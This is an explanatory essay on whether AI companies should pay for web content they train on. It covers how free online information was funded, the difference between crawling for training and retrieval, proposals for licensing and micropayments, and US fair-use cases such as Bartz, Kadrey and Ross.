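# Should AI companies pay for information that was free online? The market for training data and its effects

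## Why so much information was free online, and who paid for it

Training data is the text, images, sound or code from which an AI model learns its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Companies that build chatbots and other generative AI, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took much of their training data from the public web without asking or paying the owners. Scraped material made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Some developers have since begun to buy licences, which are permissions to use a work on stated terms, usually for payment. Publishers want them to buy many more, but developers mostly answer that the law does not require it. Courts and governments are still deciding who is right.

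For about thirty years, people could read most of the web for free, although writing, checking and hosting it cost money. The people and organizations that paid usually expected something in return.

### What "free" means

In everyday use, "free" information online can mean information that is free to read, free to copy, or unowned. A page is free to read if anyone can open it without paying, and free to copy if its owner lets others reproduce it. It is unowned if nobody holds a right over it that they could sell or give away.

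Most web pages are free to read, but putting a page online for free does not give up the copyright in it. In the United States, copyright attaches automatically to whatever a person publishes, including blog posts, and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, as the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly points out in a 2024 essay on AI and copyright. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer and author, put 51 of his works on a free personal website, then sued Google for $2.55 million because its search engine also offered stored copies of those pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for Google in *Field v. Google Inc.* (2006), partly on the ground that Field had licensed the copies by his conduct. He could grant that license only because he still owned the copyright.

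A smaller part of the web is free to copy as well. Wikipedia's text is often available under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The British government publishes many of its reports under a similar licence.

Nobody owns facts or ideas. Copyright covers the wording of a news report but not the facts in it. A reporter may spend six months establishing that a minister took a bribe, and any rival can report the bribe in different words the morning the story runs. Establishing the facts is often the expensive part of producing an article, which is one reason publishers worry about machines that are good at rewording. Once a book's copyright has expired, as with *Pride and Prejudice*, nobody owns its wording either.

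AI developers often describe their data as "publicly available", a phrase that can have more than one of these meanings. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that it is not a synonym for "authorized" and may mean only that the material was somewhere on the internet. The Pile, a collection that several developers have used to train language models, contained both Wikipedia and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

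### Cheap to share, expensive to make

Economists call a good nonrival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A recipe is nonrival because any number of families can cook from it, but a loaf of bread is not. A good is excludable if the seller can keep out people who do not pay, as a cinema does at the door. A public good is nonrival and not excludable. Street lighting is the usual example, since a lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks past and the council cannot bill each of them.

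A web article is nonrival, meaning that one person can read it without leaving less for others, but its owner can make it excludable by putting it behind a paywall. An open page therefore works like a public good only while the owner leaves it open. Once the facts in it are published, however, nobody can withdraw them or charge for access to them.

The first copy of an article may cost thousands of dollars and the next million copies almost nothing. Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, described the resulting conflict at the first Hackers Conference in autumn 1984. People usually quote only his claim that information wants to be free, which he explained by the falling cost of getting it out. By Brand's account in the Long Now Foundation's *The history of "information wants to be free"*, he first said that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable". The *Whole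 Earth Review* printed both halves of the remark in May 1985. Two years later, in the book *The Media Lab*, Brand added that every new round of devices makes the tension worse.

### Who paid for the open pages

Advertising was the main way commercial sites paid for free information. Sites let people read their pages for free and charged advertisers to reach those readers. Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browsers, has said that his team also tried hard to build payments into the browser, but failed because the banks and card companies would not cooperate.

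In Stratechery's *The Agentic Web and Original Sin*, the analyst Ben Thompson doubts that their cooperation would have changed much. Card fees use up very small payments, and a writer has to bear the whole cost of an article before knowing whether anyone will buy it. But his main point is that readers dislike having to decide whether each article is worth a few cents when plenty of others are free. Events since then mostly support this view, since people now routinely buy shoes and flights online by card, yet paying by the article has still not caught on. This evidence isn't conclusive, because card fees are still a problem for very small payments.

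In 2014 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman called advertising the web's original sin, arguing that it had accustomed people to having everything they do online collected into profiles. Thompson defends the trade overall but concedes that most of what advertising paid for was already terrible. This qualifies publishers' claims about the value of the open web, because much of it existed to fill the space around ads.

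Subscriptions paid for another part of the free information. A minority of readers pay, and their money also funds pages that anyone can open, such as the free essays on Thompson's Stratechery. According to Thompson, subscribers buy the regular delivery of something well defined, and no single article matters very much.

Many authors published online to build a reputation that would bring them work, not to make money from the page itself. One artist told the U.S. Copyright Office that they had posted art online "to build my career" and felt sick that AI companies could now take it. Academics, programmers and consultants publish for much the same reason.

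Taxpayers and donors also paid for some of the information that was free online. Public money pays for official statistics, court opinions and much medical research. PubMed Central, a free archive, holds nearly five million biomedical papers. Donations pay for Wikipedia's servers, and volunteers write the encyclopedia.

Volunteers also wrote the content of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Some long-standing contributors protested when the company agreed to let OpenAI train on their answers, though they had reserved no right to payment. O'Reilly interprets the protest as being about credit for what they knew, which an AI model's output might no longer give them.

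Under these arrangements, people stand to lose different things when readers use a chatbot instead of visiting their sites. A public health agency achieves its purpose if a chatbot passes on its advice correctly, even if nobody visits the agency's site. A volunteer may want only to be credited. A site funded by advertising needs readers to visit, and a newspaper that sells subscriptions needs enough visitors that a few will subscribe.

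### Copies in exchange for visitors

For most of the web's history, search engines brought in those readers, and they had to copy the pages to do it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada described the process in Field's case. Google used a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages. Google then stored each page's code and added the page to a searchable index. When a page matched a search, Google displayed its title, a short extract and its address, and clicking the title took the reader to the site.

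Site owners let search engines copy their content without a signed contract. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) gives the terms as the owners understood them: "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic". Owners could show those visitors advertisements, sell them subscriptions, or enjoy having an audience. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in presenting the old deal as a fair one that AI companies broke. But O'Reilly, who sells no such tools, describes the bargain in nearly the same words.

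Early American rulings also relied on it. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a search engine could show thumbnail copies of a photographer's pictures under fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to the Association of Research Libraries (2007), the court ruled this way largely because a thumbnail did not replace the full-sized picture, which users still had to visit the photographer's site to see. In Field's case, the court also presumed consent, because Field knew that a short tag in the page's code would have stopped Google from offering stored copies and left it out.

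Very few sites ever opted out of search, which O'Reilly takes as substantial evidence that owners saw the benefit. They surely did, but they also had no real alternative. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put Google's share of referral traffic (visits that arrive through a link in a search engine or an AI answer) at about 88%, so most people would not have found a site that refused Google's crawler. The low rate of refusal shows that owners valued the visitors more than anything they lost by the copying. It is little evidence of what they would have accepted from a company that copied their pages and sent no visitors.

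### What an AI developer does with a page

AI developers use web pages in two ways. One is training, which happens before any user asks anything. The developer downloads pages with its own crawler or takes them from an existing archive such as Common Crawl, which offers copies of more than 250 billion pages. It then filters out junk and duplicates, and removes "next" buttons, like counts and, in some cases, the name of the author or copyright owner from the remaining pages. It combines these pages with other collections, and may make favoured sources such as Wikipedia appear more often.

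Software then breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. The model takes the start of a passage and predicts the next token. Given "There are few", from a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice*, it should predict "people". The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection, leaving the developer with a very large file of numbers.

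That file mostly holds a blend of what the model learned from countless pages, not copies of them, and it usually has no record of which page something came from. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the U.S. Copyright Office that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures it was trained on take up about 80,000. But models do memorise some passages. One study found that a mid-sized language model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a dataset of over 200 million documents, so even a small percentage can be a lot of text.

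Retrieval begins with a user's question, such as which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. Anthropic's chatbot Claude can write a few search queries, which the surrounding software sends to a search engine. The software then gives the model the question and the full text of the top results, and the model writes its answer from those articles. In another version, the developer copies pages into a database beforehand, and the software searches that instead. Either way, the software can identify the pages used for each answer and link to them.

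This is why retrieval, unlike training, resembles search. A training crawler has no referral mechanism, according to PPC Land. The copying can be identical for both, but the use differs. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for ChatGPT's search feature, and a site can refuse the first while accepting the second. If a site accepts both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also distinguishes the two uses. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their search content from AI training and from "grounding", its term for retrieval.

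Training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, by Weiss and colleagues' count of crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. The effect on the old exchange can be measured by how many pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends back. Anthropic crawled about 287,000 pages per visitor in January 2025 and 38,000 in July, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). In between, Anthropic gave Claude a web search feature with clickable sources, which probably explains part of the drop, though lighter crawling would also lower the figure. By the third quarter of 2026, the figure was 988 for Anthropic and about 5 for Google, according to TechnologyChecker's analysis of Cloudflare's data.

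Even when an AI product links to its sources, readers may not visit them. Perplexity built its business on retrieval and cites its sources prominently, yet in that same quarter it crawled 1,083 pages for every visitor it sent. A full answer often removes the reason to click that a search result gives readers.

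## The argument that AI training puts a price back on published knowledge

If a chatbot's answer replaces the visit, the owner of a page loses the main reason for leaving it open. Several writers and executives conclude that AI companies will have to pay for what they copy, and that published knowledge will have a price again. Their versions differ, but the common argument goes roughly like this:

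1. Pages were free to read because their owners could sell the reader's attention.
2. AI products pass on the information in a page without delivering that attention.
3. AI developers are few and rich, so they can pay on a scale that scattered readers never could.
4. They need a steady supply of new material written by people.
5. So owners will shut out developers that don't pay, and a price will return.

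The first four claims are each at least partly right. The fifth doesn't follow from them as easily as it seems to, because a developer who needs new writing may not need it from any particular owner.

### Attention as payment

Ben Thompson begins his version of the argument with advertising. Because anyone can copy a page endlessly, he argues in his Stratechery essay, human attention is the only scarce thing online, and advertising was one of the best ways to make money from it. Advertising stops working when the visitor is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing ten hotel sites and booking a room. "Bots don't click on ads," Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in an interview that Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*.

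According to Cloudflare, software made 57.4% of requests for web content by June 2026, but that share doesn't measure lost readers. A crawler can fetch a page a thousand times for training without replacing a human visit, and Prince expects machine traffic to multiply without human traffic falling. Counts of crawler visits for each reader sent back to a site have the same weakness, and they also vary widely between sources. *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代* (Tsuchimoto, 2026) gives 42,000 for Anthropic, more than forty times TechnologyChecker's figure for the third quarter of 2026.

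Human visits are better evidence. Weiss and colleagues report that these have fallen by as much as 40% in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories, but they don't separate the effect of AI answers from other causes. AI products do take information from sites without sending them visitors, but search engines started doing this earlier, so some of the loss predates chatbots. Cloudflare cites research finding that Google's answer box, which came before its AI summaries, already answered 75% of mobile searches without the user leaving Google.

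The claim that owners could sell attention applies mainly to commercial sites. Many people published to be recognised, and a fee is a poor replacement for recognition. Someone who answers gardening questions for the thanks will not feel compensated by a fraction of a cent. Prince seems to have noticed the problem. He told Brady (2026), in *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web*, that he had concentrated on getting people paid and worried that nobody had thought enough about getting them recognised.

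### Rich buyers, and few of them

Thompson thinks AI agents could make the tiny payments that readers never would, because software can decide in milliseconds whether to pay, a decision people find tiresome. Advertising exchanges already run auctions for fractions of a penny whenever someone loads a page. He proposes that AI providers pay each source according to how often their answers cite it. They would pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value in dollars and cost little or nothing to transfer. He calls this possible but not probable.

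Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed something similar. Werdmuller's *Why micropayments can't save news* quotes an interview in which Altman imagines his agent paying 17 cents to read and summarise an article, while he could pay a dollar to read the whole thing himself. This is the old idea of readers paying by the article, which has a bad record, except that software does the choosing. Agents spare readers the tiresome decision about each article, but somebody still has to put money in the wallet. Flattr, a browser extension that paid sites on a reader's behalf, had trouble getting enough people to do that, as Werdmuller recounts, and closed in 2023.

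In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince*, from September 2025, Prince suggests that each AI company pay a dollar a year per monthly user into a pool for content creators. He puts the pool at about $10 billion, roughly what he says the web earns from advertising outside closed platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. At a dollar each, that would take ten billion users. Weiss and colleagues count 2.5 billion people who regularly use generative AI, so the pool would come to $2.5 billion if each person counted once, and more if people who use several products counted several times. But Prince offers the dollar only as a starting point for discussion, and four dollars per person would raise the full $10 billion. By his figures, OpenAI alone was already spending more than that each year on access to chips, so the large developers can clearly afford to pay something.

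Having few buyers makes it easier to find someone to bill, but it also tends to keep the price down. This worry is central to "data as labour", which Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues proposed in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), before chatbots were popular. They meant the data people produce when they tag a photograph, talk to a voice assistant or review a barbershop. Technology companies treat this data as capital that they have found and own. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues proposed treating it as work and paying the people who produce it.

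Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, explain the obstacle in a commentary of the same name. They write that the big platforms are monopsonists, buyers that face so little competition that they can hold down prices. A monopsonist pays less than buyers in a competitive market would, and also buys less. Their remedies include more competition, legal rights over data, and "data labor unions" that could bargain for users and call strikes. On this analysis, rich buyers may well pay nothing until the sellers organise. Prince would like more buyers instead, and told Brady that he was hoping for 500,000 AI companies, not five.

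There are also many sellers. Sy Damle, a lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that AI needs so much data that even collective licensing, in which one body sells permission on behalf of many owners, can't work. His client invests in companies that would have to pay. A pool like Prince's would avoid millions of separate contracts, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the pool.

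### New writing, and who supplies it

Prince says AI companies need chips, talent and content, and he expects the first two to become plentiful. The companies would then compete on exclusive content, as Netflix does. Cloudflare compares a model to Swiss cheese, with holes where it lacks information, and argues that a page that fills a hole is worth more than one that repeats what thousands of others contain.

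The need is easiest to see with news, because no model can work out from old text how a council voted last night. OpenAI already pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, according to Prince's remarks in Southern (2026), *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. But developers already hold copies of a great many older pages, and an owner who blocks crawlers today can't take those copies back.

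A developer that needs human reporting also doesn't have to license it from a publisher. Prince himself asks what would happen if Altman set up his own version of the Associated Press, the news agency. He points out that plenty of journalists are out of work and that opening bureaus isn't that expensive. He thinks the result would be dangerous, and compares it to the Medici family's patronage in Renaissance Florence, with perhaps five powerful backers paying for everything. It would also give developers new material without putting a price on anyone else's pages.

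Owners can charge only if they can withhold something that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Thompson objected to Prince that if 45% of owners hold out for payment, developers can use the other 55%. Prince replied that owners are protected if their material is unique. Reddit, a collection of user forums, blocked crawlers, including Google's, until the companies paid. By his account, it earned seven times as much from AI licensing as *The New York Times*, although the two archives are broadly similar in size. He thinks this is because several newspapers report the same facts, while nobody else has Reddit's conversations.

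That may be right, but Reddit also blocked crawlers aggressively, and its users add new posts all day. The comparison can't separate what buyers paid for uniqueness from what they paid for access to blocked content or a constant supply of new posts.

Weiss and colleagues say that a market "has emerged", and count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to make up fully for lost advertising and referral income. Given Cloudflare's stake in this market, that concession deserves more weight than the claim that a market has emerged. The agreements show that some owners can charge, but they are weak evidence that owners in general will.

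### A price that bypasses the author

Knowledge can also acquire a price without its producers being paid. The academic Cyril Hédoin raises this concern in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*, where he compares AI companies with the publishers of scholarly journals. Academics write articles and review each other's work, mostly without payment from the publisher, and their universities then pay high subscription fees to read the results. Everyone involved can see that this is absurd, but a young academic who needs publications to get a job can't risk boycotting the system.

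Hédoin argues that AI companies likewise got most of their material without paying the people who made it, and now charge for access to what they built from it. He expects prices to rise once businesses depend on the products. People who can't afford the better versions would fall behind, and private companies would gain the power to decide who may know what. He grants that AI companies add far more than journal publishers do, since their models can produce new knowledge. He also grants that no one would develop the technology without some way to charge for it.

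The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a journal's paywall often blocks access to the article itself, whereas a web page stays just as free to read after a developer has trained on it. Hédoin's fears therefore depend on open pages gradually disappearing, or on AI systems producing knowledge that people can't get anywhere else, both of which could happen. He would prefer AI companies to pay for their training material, but considers this "clearly difficult" and settles for a tax on their profits, which might fund a basic income.

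O'Reilly thinks it would be easier and fairer to charge for answers than for training. A developer that buys a training licence pays once and keeps the benefit. As he puts it, "once you've licensed the chicken, the licensee gets the eggs." His company runs a subscription library of technical books and courses, and its AI feature answers questions by retrieving material from that library. This lets the company pay each author in proportion to their contribution to the answer.

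The company already has contracts with its authors and subscription money to share, while the open web has neither. O'Reilly also admits that assigning credit is hard when an answer merely resembles someone's work. If a model generates a song that sounds like Taylor Swift, the hundred closest matches might be Swift and 99 imitators, and it isn't obvious who should get the money.

Thompson's payments for citations rest on the same principle, and Cloudflare is now testing a service that pays publishers according to use. These schemes mainly put a price on retrieval, so they would do little for an author whose work helped train a model but never appears as a source.

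### Restored or new

Newspapers and encyclopedias had prices before the web, so the idea that AI training puts a price back on them makes some sense. But readers paid for a printed copy, not for the right to train a machine on the archive. Advertisers also often covered much of the cost. Westenberg compares the free web to the penny press, the cheap nineteenth-century American newspapers that relied heavily on advertising.

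Forum answers and hobby pages never had a price. Reddit, one of the best-known sellers of training data, is therefore an awkward example for anyone who talks of restoring one, because it sells conversations that people wrote for free. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hope to "restore a functioning market for user contributions", yet Lanier and Weyl describe the same market as missing. The Internet Governance Project (2025) calls Cloudflare's plan "data enclosure", after the fencing of common land, though it allows that an open marketplace could improve on secret deals between pairs of companies. "Enclosure" is more accurate than "restoration" for material that anyone could read and few people ever sold. Prince replies that the web was never free, because Google sent sites visitors in return for their content. That describes news sites well but is a poor account of forums whose members wanted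 only to help each other.

Buyers are also probably not paying for knowledge. Wikimedia Enterprise, a service from the organisation behind Wikipedia, charges companies for high-volume access to text that anyone may already copy for free. Its customers are paying for a reliable feed and for the load they put on the servers. A company that licenses news may be paying for early access, a convenient format, or a promise not to sue. That promise would lose most of its value if courts ruled that training never needs permission, but the facts in the articles would stay free however the courts ruled.

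### Authors who meant it to be free

Many authors don't want a price put on their work. In *Wait, not like that*, Molly White, who writes about technology and supports free licensing, describes people who shared their work freely and were dismayed to find AI companies using it. She understands the urge to put up a paywall or choose a stricter licence, but thinks it mostly hurts the wrong people. Paywalls keep out readers without money, and tests meant to stop bots also stop some disabled people. A stricter licence may not stop the copying either, since AI companies have trained on works whose authors reserved every right. White doubts it matters whether a child learns that carbon dioxide traps heat by reading Wikipedia or by asking ChatGPT, which learned it from Wikipedia, because the volunteer who wrote the article wanted the child to know.

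Critics usually reply that these authors are subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. White takes this objection seriously and calls the companies' relationship with free knowledge "vampiric". But a company that profits from a Wikipedia article leaves no less of it for the child. The damage comes from crawlers, which add to Wikipedia's bandwidth and engineering costs, and from AI answers that don't name Wikipedia, which deprive it of future editors and donors.

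White would therefore charge for the load and insist on credit, but leave the knowledge free. This suits Wikipedia, which is large enough to run a paid feed that companies will buy. Someone who runs a small site about moths has no such service to sell. White suggests that people like this could bargain collectively, as unions do. But a union can withdraw its members' labour, and it is hard to see what these people could withdraw if they are determined to keep their pages open.

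## Whether copyright law gives publishers a right to charge for training

The owner of a free web page may still have a legal right to refuse permission to train on it. If copyright law requires developers to get that permission, the owner can demand payment for it, no matter how easy the page is to copy. Otherwise, the owner can sell only other things, such as a faster feed or access to paywalled pages.

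In the United States, whether publishers have a right to charge for training depends on fair use. A developer that downloads an article and feeds it to a training program makes copies, and copying normally needs the owner's consent. Developers rarely deny that they copy, but they argue that it is fair use. Congress has never said whether training qualifies, so judges decide case by case, and only a few have ruled so far.

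### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh together, without saying how much each one counts.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges are lenient towards copying they consider transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A parody of a song is a standard example. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, makes the developers' case on this factor. It argues that a newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies it to teach a model statistical patterns in language. The model can then edit an email or write a skit. Publishers reply that developers train models on good prose so that the models can write prose, often for the same readers.

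The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Copyright protects a poem more strongly than a factual report, so this factor helps developers a little when they copy news and hurts them when they copy novels. Judges seldom give this factor much weight.

The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took. Developers usually take all of it, but that can still be fair use. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books for a search tool that displayed only snippets, because the court focused on how much text reached the public. That test favors developers whose models almost never reproduce their training data.

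The fourth factor is the effect on the potential market for the copied work, or on its value. The Supreme Court once called this "undoubtedly the single most important" factor, though it has since stressed the first one too. Judges may also consider what the public gains from the copying. Publishers say that training harms their market because models reproduce their articles, developers don't pay for licences, and models produce large amounts of competing text. Hardly anyone denies that a chatbot reproducing a paywalled article could harm the newspaper. The claims about unpaid licences and competing text are much more disputed.

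### Whether a missed fee is a loss

A publisher that sells licences will naturally say that an unlicensed developer has cost it a fee. The trouble is that this argument is circular:

1. The publisher says it lost a fee because the developer copied its articles without paying.
2. It lost a fee only if the developer owed one.
3. The developer owed one only if the law required permission.
4. The law required permission only if the copying was not fair use.
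5. Whether the copying was fair use is what the judge is trying to decide.

So the publisher has to assume it wins in order to show the harm that would help it win. And if every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would go against every defendant, since an owner can name a price for anything. Even a critic who quoted three lines of a novel in a hostile review would have harmed the novelist, who might have liked to charge for them.

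The usual reply is that some fees are real because people already pay them. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose library photocopied journal articles for its scientists. Publishers were already selling permission for such copies through a clearing house, and the court counted the missed fees as harm. It said that lost fees count only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Novelists have no such market for hostile reviews, since few would sell a licence to someone who wanted to mock them. The majority denied that its reasoning was circular, because the chance to pay didn't settle the case by itself.

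On this view, the dozens of agreements between publishers and AI companies should help even publishers that have not sold anything, but this depends on what the buyers were paying for. The US Department of Justice points out that publishers can sell developers special access to live or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. A company that pays for a live feed would probably do so under any ruling, so its contract is weak evidence of a market for permission to train. Other companies may pay mainly to avoid being sued. If judges treat those payments as proof of a market, companies that paid because they were unsure of the law will have helped create a legal obligation to pay.

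Ignoring new markets is no better, since developers could then stop a market from forming by refusing to pay, and publishers would lose in court because nobody had paid them. So a judge can't resolve the circularity just by looking at how many licensing contracts exist.

Judges have often avoided this problem by returning to the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. In 2006 the federal appeals court in New York considered an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced seven concert images at a small size. The book's publisher had tried to license them but failed to agree on a fee. The court didn't count the lost fee as harm, because the book used the images for a new purpose, as historical illustrations. The lost fees did count in the Texaco case, because the company's scientists had used the journal articles much as any subscriber would.

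This approach is sensible, but it makes the licensing market much less important than publishers suggest, because missed fees count only if the publisher has already won the argument about purpose.

The U.S. Copyright Office gave the market a larger role in its May 2025 report. The Office thought that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences are available or likely to be, but that there may be no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing can't be overcome. The law professor Matthew Sag, who supports fair use for training and co-wrote a brief on the subject in the *Ross* case, thinks such obstacles are normal. He expects a market for a few concentrated sources such as Reddit, but none for the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs.

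If both are correct, Reddit could have a right to charge while the person with the small site about moths has none. That would be strange, since copyright protects the moth pages as much as any forum post.

### Two rulings in June 2025

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training was fair use on the facts before them. Both refused to count lost licence fees as harm.

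In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had bought and scanned many print books, and had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup found the training "transformative—spectacularly so". The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup wrote that charging people each time they draw on a book they have read "would be unthinkable". He accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act gave authors no right to it.

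But Judge Alsup also held that Anthropic could not defend its permanent library of pirated books by saying that it wanted them for training. The headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) gives both parts of the ruling. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, in a deal that Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* describes as resolving allegations of piracy. The settlement is therefore weak support for charging for web pages, because a newspaper that lets anyone open an article can't easily claim that a developer who opened it was using a pirated copy.

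In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its language model, Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had no evidence of market harm, and Meta won. Chhabria dismissed as circular the argument that the authors were harmed by missing out on licensing fees for training.

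Yet Chhabria expected that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", because models could do so much damage to the market for human writing. That part of the opinion didn't affect the result, so it isn't binding, and the ruling itself covers only the thirteen authors who sued. They asked him in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

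### What the Ross ruling decided

A developer lost the first case on AI training to reach a federal appeals court, but the tool at issue was not a chatbot and could not write original text.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence set out to build a rival. A lawyer would type in a question, and Ross's software would return passages from about ten million court opinions, which copyright doesn't cover. The software needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions, so Ross hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

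The writers found it easiest to turn Westlaw's headnotes into the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. For 2,243 headnotes, the trial judge found the questions so close to Westlaw's wording that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched to it.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that Ross's use of them was unfair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for "a highly similar purpose".

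The court based its holding on direct competition and similar purpose, but some reports have turned it into a much broader rule. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that training is not fair use where a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Mills later concedes that the ruling is deliberately narrow and didn't address generative AI.

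Publishers will want to use the court's comments on licensing. Mills quotes the court as saying that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing", and that the lack of licences to outsiders didn't disprove this. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search feature.

There was little evidence for this market. Ross argued that it was the only company that had ever used headnotes to train AI, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had asked for a licence and, when refused, had paid a third party. That shows there was one willing buyer, but the owner was unwilling to sell to it. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had earlier been unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell headnotes as training data, and had left the question to a jury. In his 2025 ruling, quoted in Sookman (2025), he called the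 potential market in "data to train legal AIs" obvious.

This looks like the circular argument again, except that the court in *Ross* also found that the use had a purpose highly similar to the original's, much as in the Texaco case. The ruling is compatible with the ones in San Francisco because the courts counted missed fees against a company building a substitute for the original, but not when the judge found a new purpose.

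Jahner (2026) pointed out before the argument, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that *Ross* differs from the chatbot cases in several ways, which don't all favour the same side. Headnotes are less creative than novels or most journalism, so an author might expect stronger protection than Thomson Reuters got. But few developers compete with an author as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot which summarises the morning's news is a rival, but it would have a harder time arguing this about a model that people mostly use to write code.

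Both camps treat the decision as important. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) complains that the court did "a disservice to fair use". The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

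### The dispute over market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none copies theirs. Its great advantage for publishers is that it doesn't assume the right to a licence fee that they are trying to establish. If readers buy machine-written thrillers instead of human-written ones, the human authors lose sales whether or not anyone owed them a licence fee.

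The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in its May 2025 report, while admitting that this was uncharted territory. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances the model was trained on. The statute refers to the "effect" on the market and doesn't limit this to the effect of lookalikes. Chhabria took a similar view in *Kadrey*, where he worried about the "potential to flood the market with competing works". He doubted that famous authors would lose many readers, and was more concerned that unknown ones might never get noticed.

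The US Department of Justice rejects all of this in its statement of 1 September 2026. It argues that copyright protects an author's expression but gives no one a right to be free of competition. No one owns the detective story as a genre, so copyright doesn't protect an older detective story from losing sales to a new one that borrows no protected wording, plot or character. The department adds that Chhabria reached his view without proper argument from the parties and seemed to admit that no court had ever decided a case on the basis of indirect dilution.

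Its best-known example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. She later called him her greatest influence. The department says that by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published, because she had copied his work to train herself and then competed with other authors.

As the example shows, learning from a writer and then competing with them is surely not a wrong in itself. But the example leaves out Chhabria's main worry, which was scale. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Chhabria replied that a class of children is nothing like a product that lets one person produce countless books. Didion published a shelf of books over half a century. If the fourth factor is about effects, the size of the effect should presumably matter.

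A more serious problem for dilution is causation. Suppose a model was trained on a million novels. Without any one of them, it would produce almost exactly as many thrillers, of almost exactly the same quality. Copying that one novel therefore did its author almost no harm, even if the model ended the author's career. Counting all the novels together solves this problem, since a model trained on no novels would presumably write worse ones. But the injury is then to novelists as a group, and copyright gives rights to the owners of particular works. Dilution might be a good reason for Congress to help writers, but it fits awkwardly with current law.

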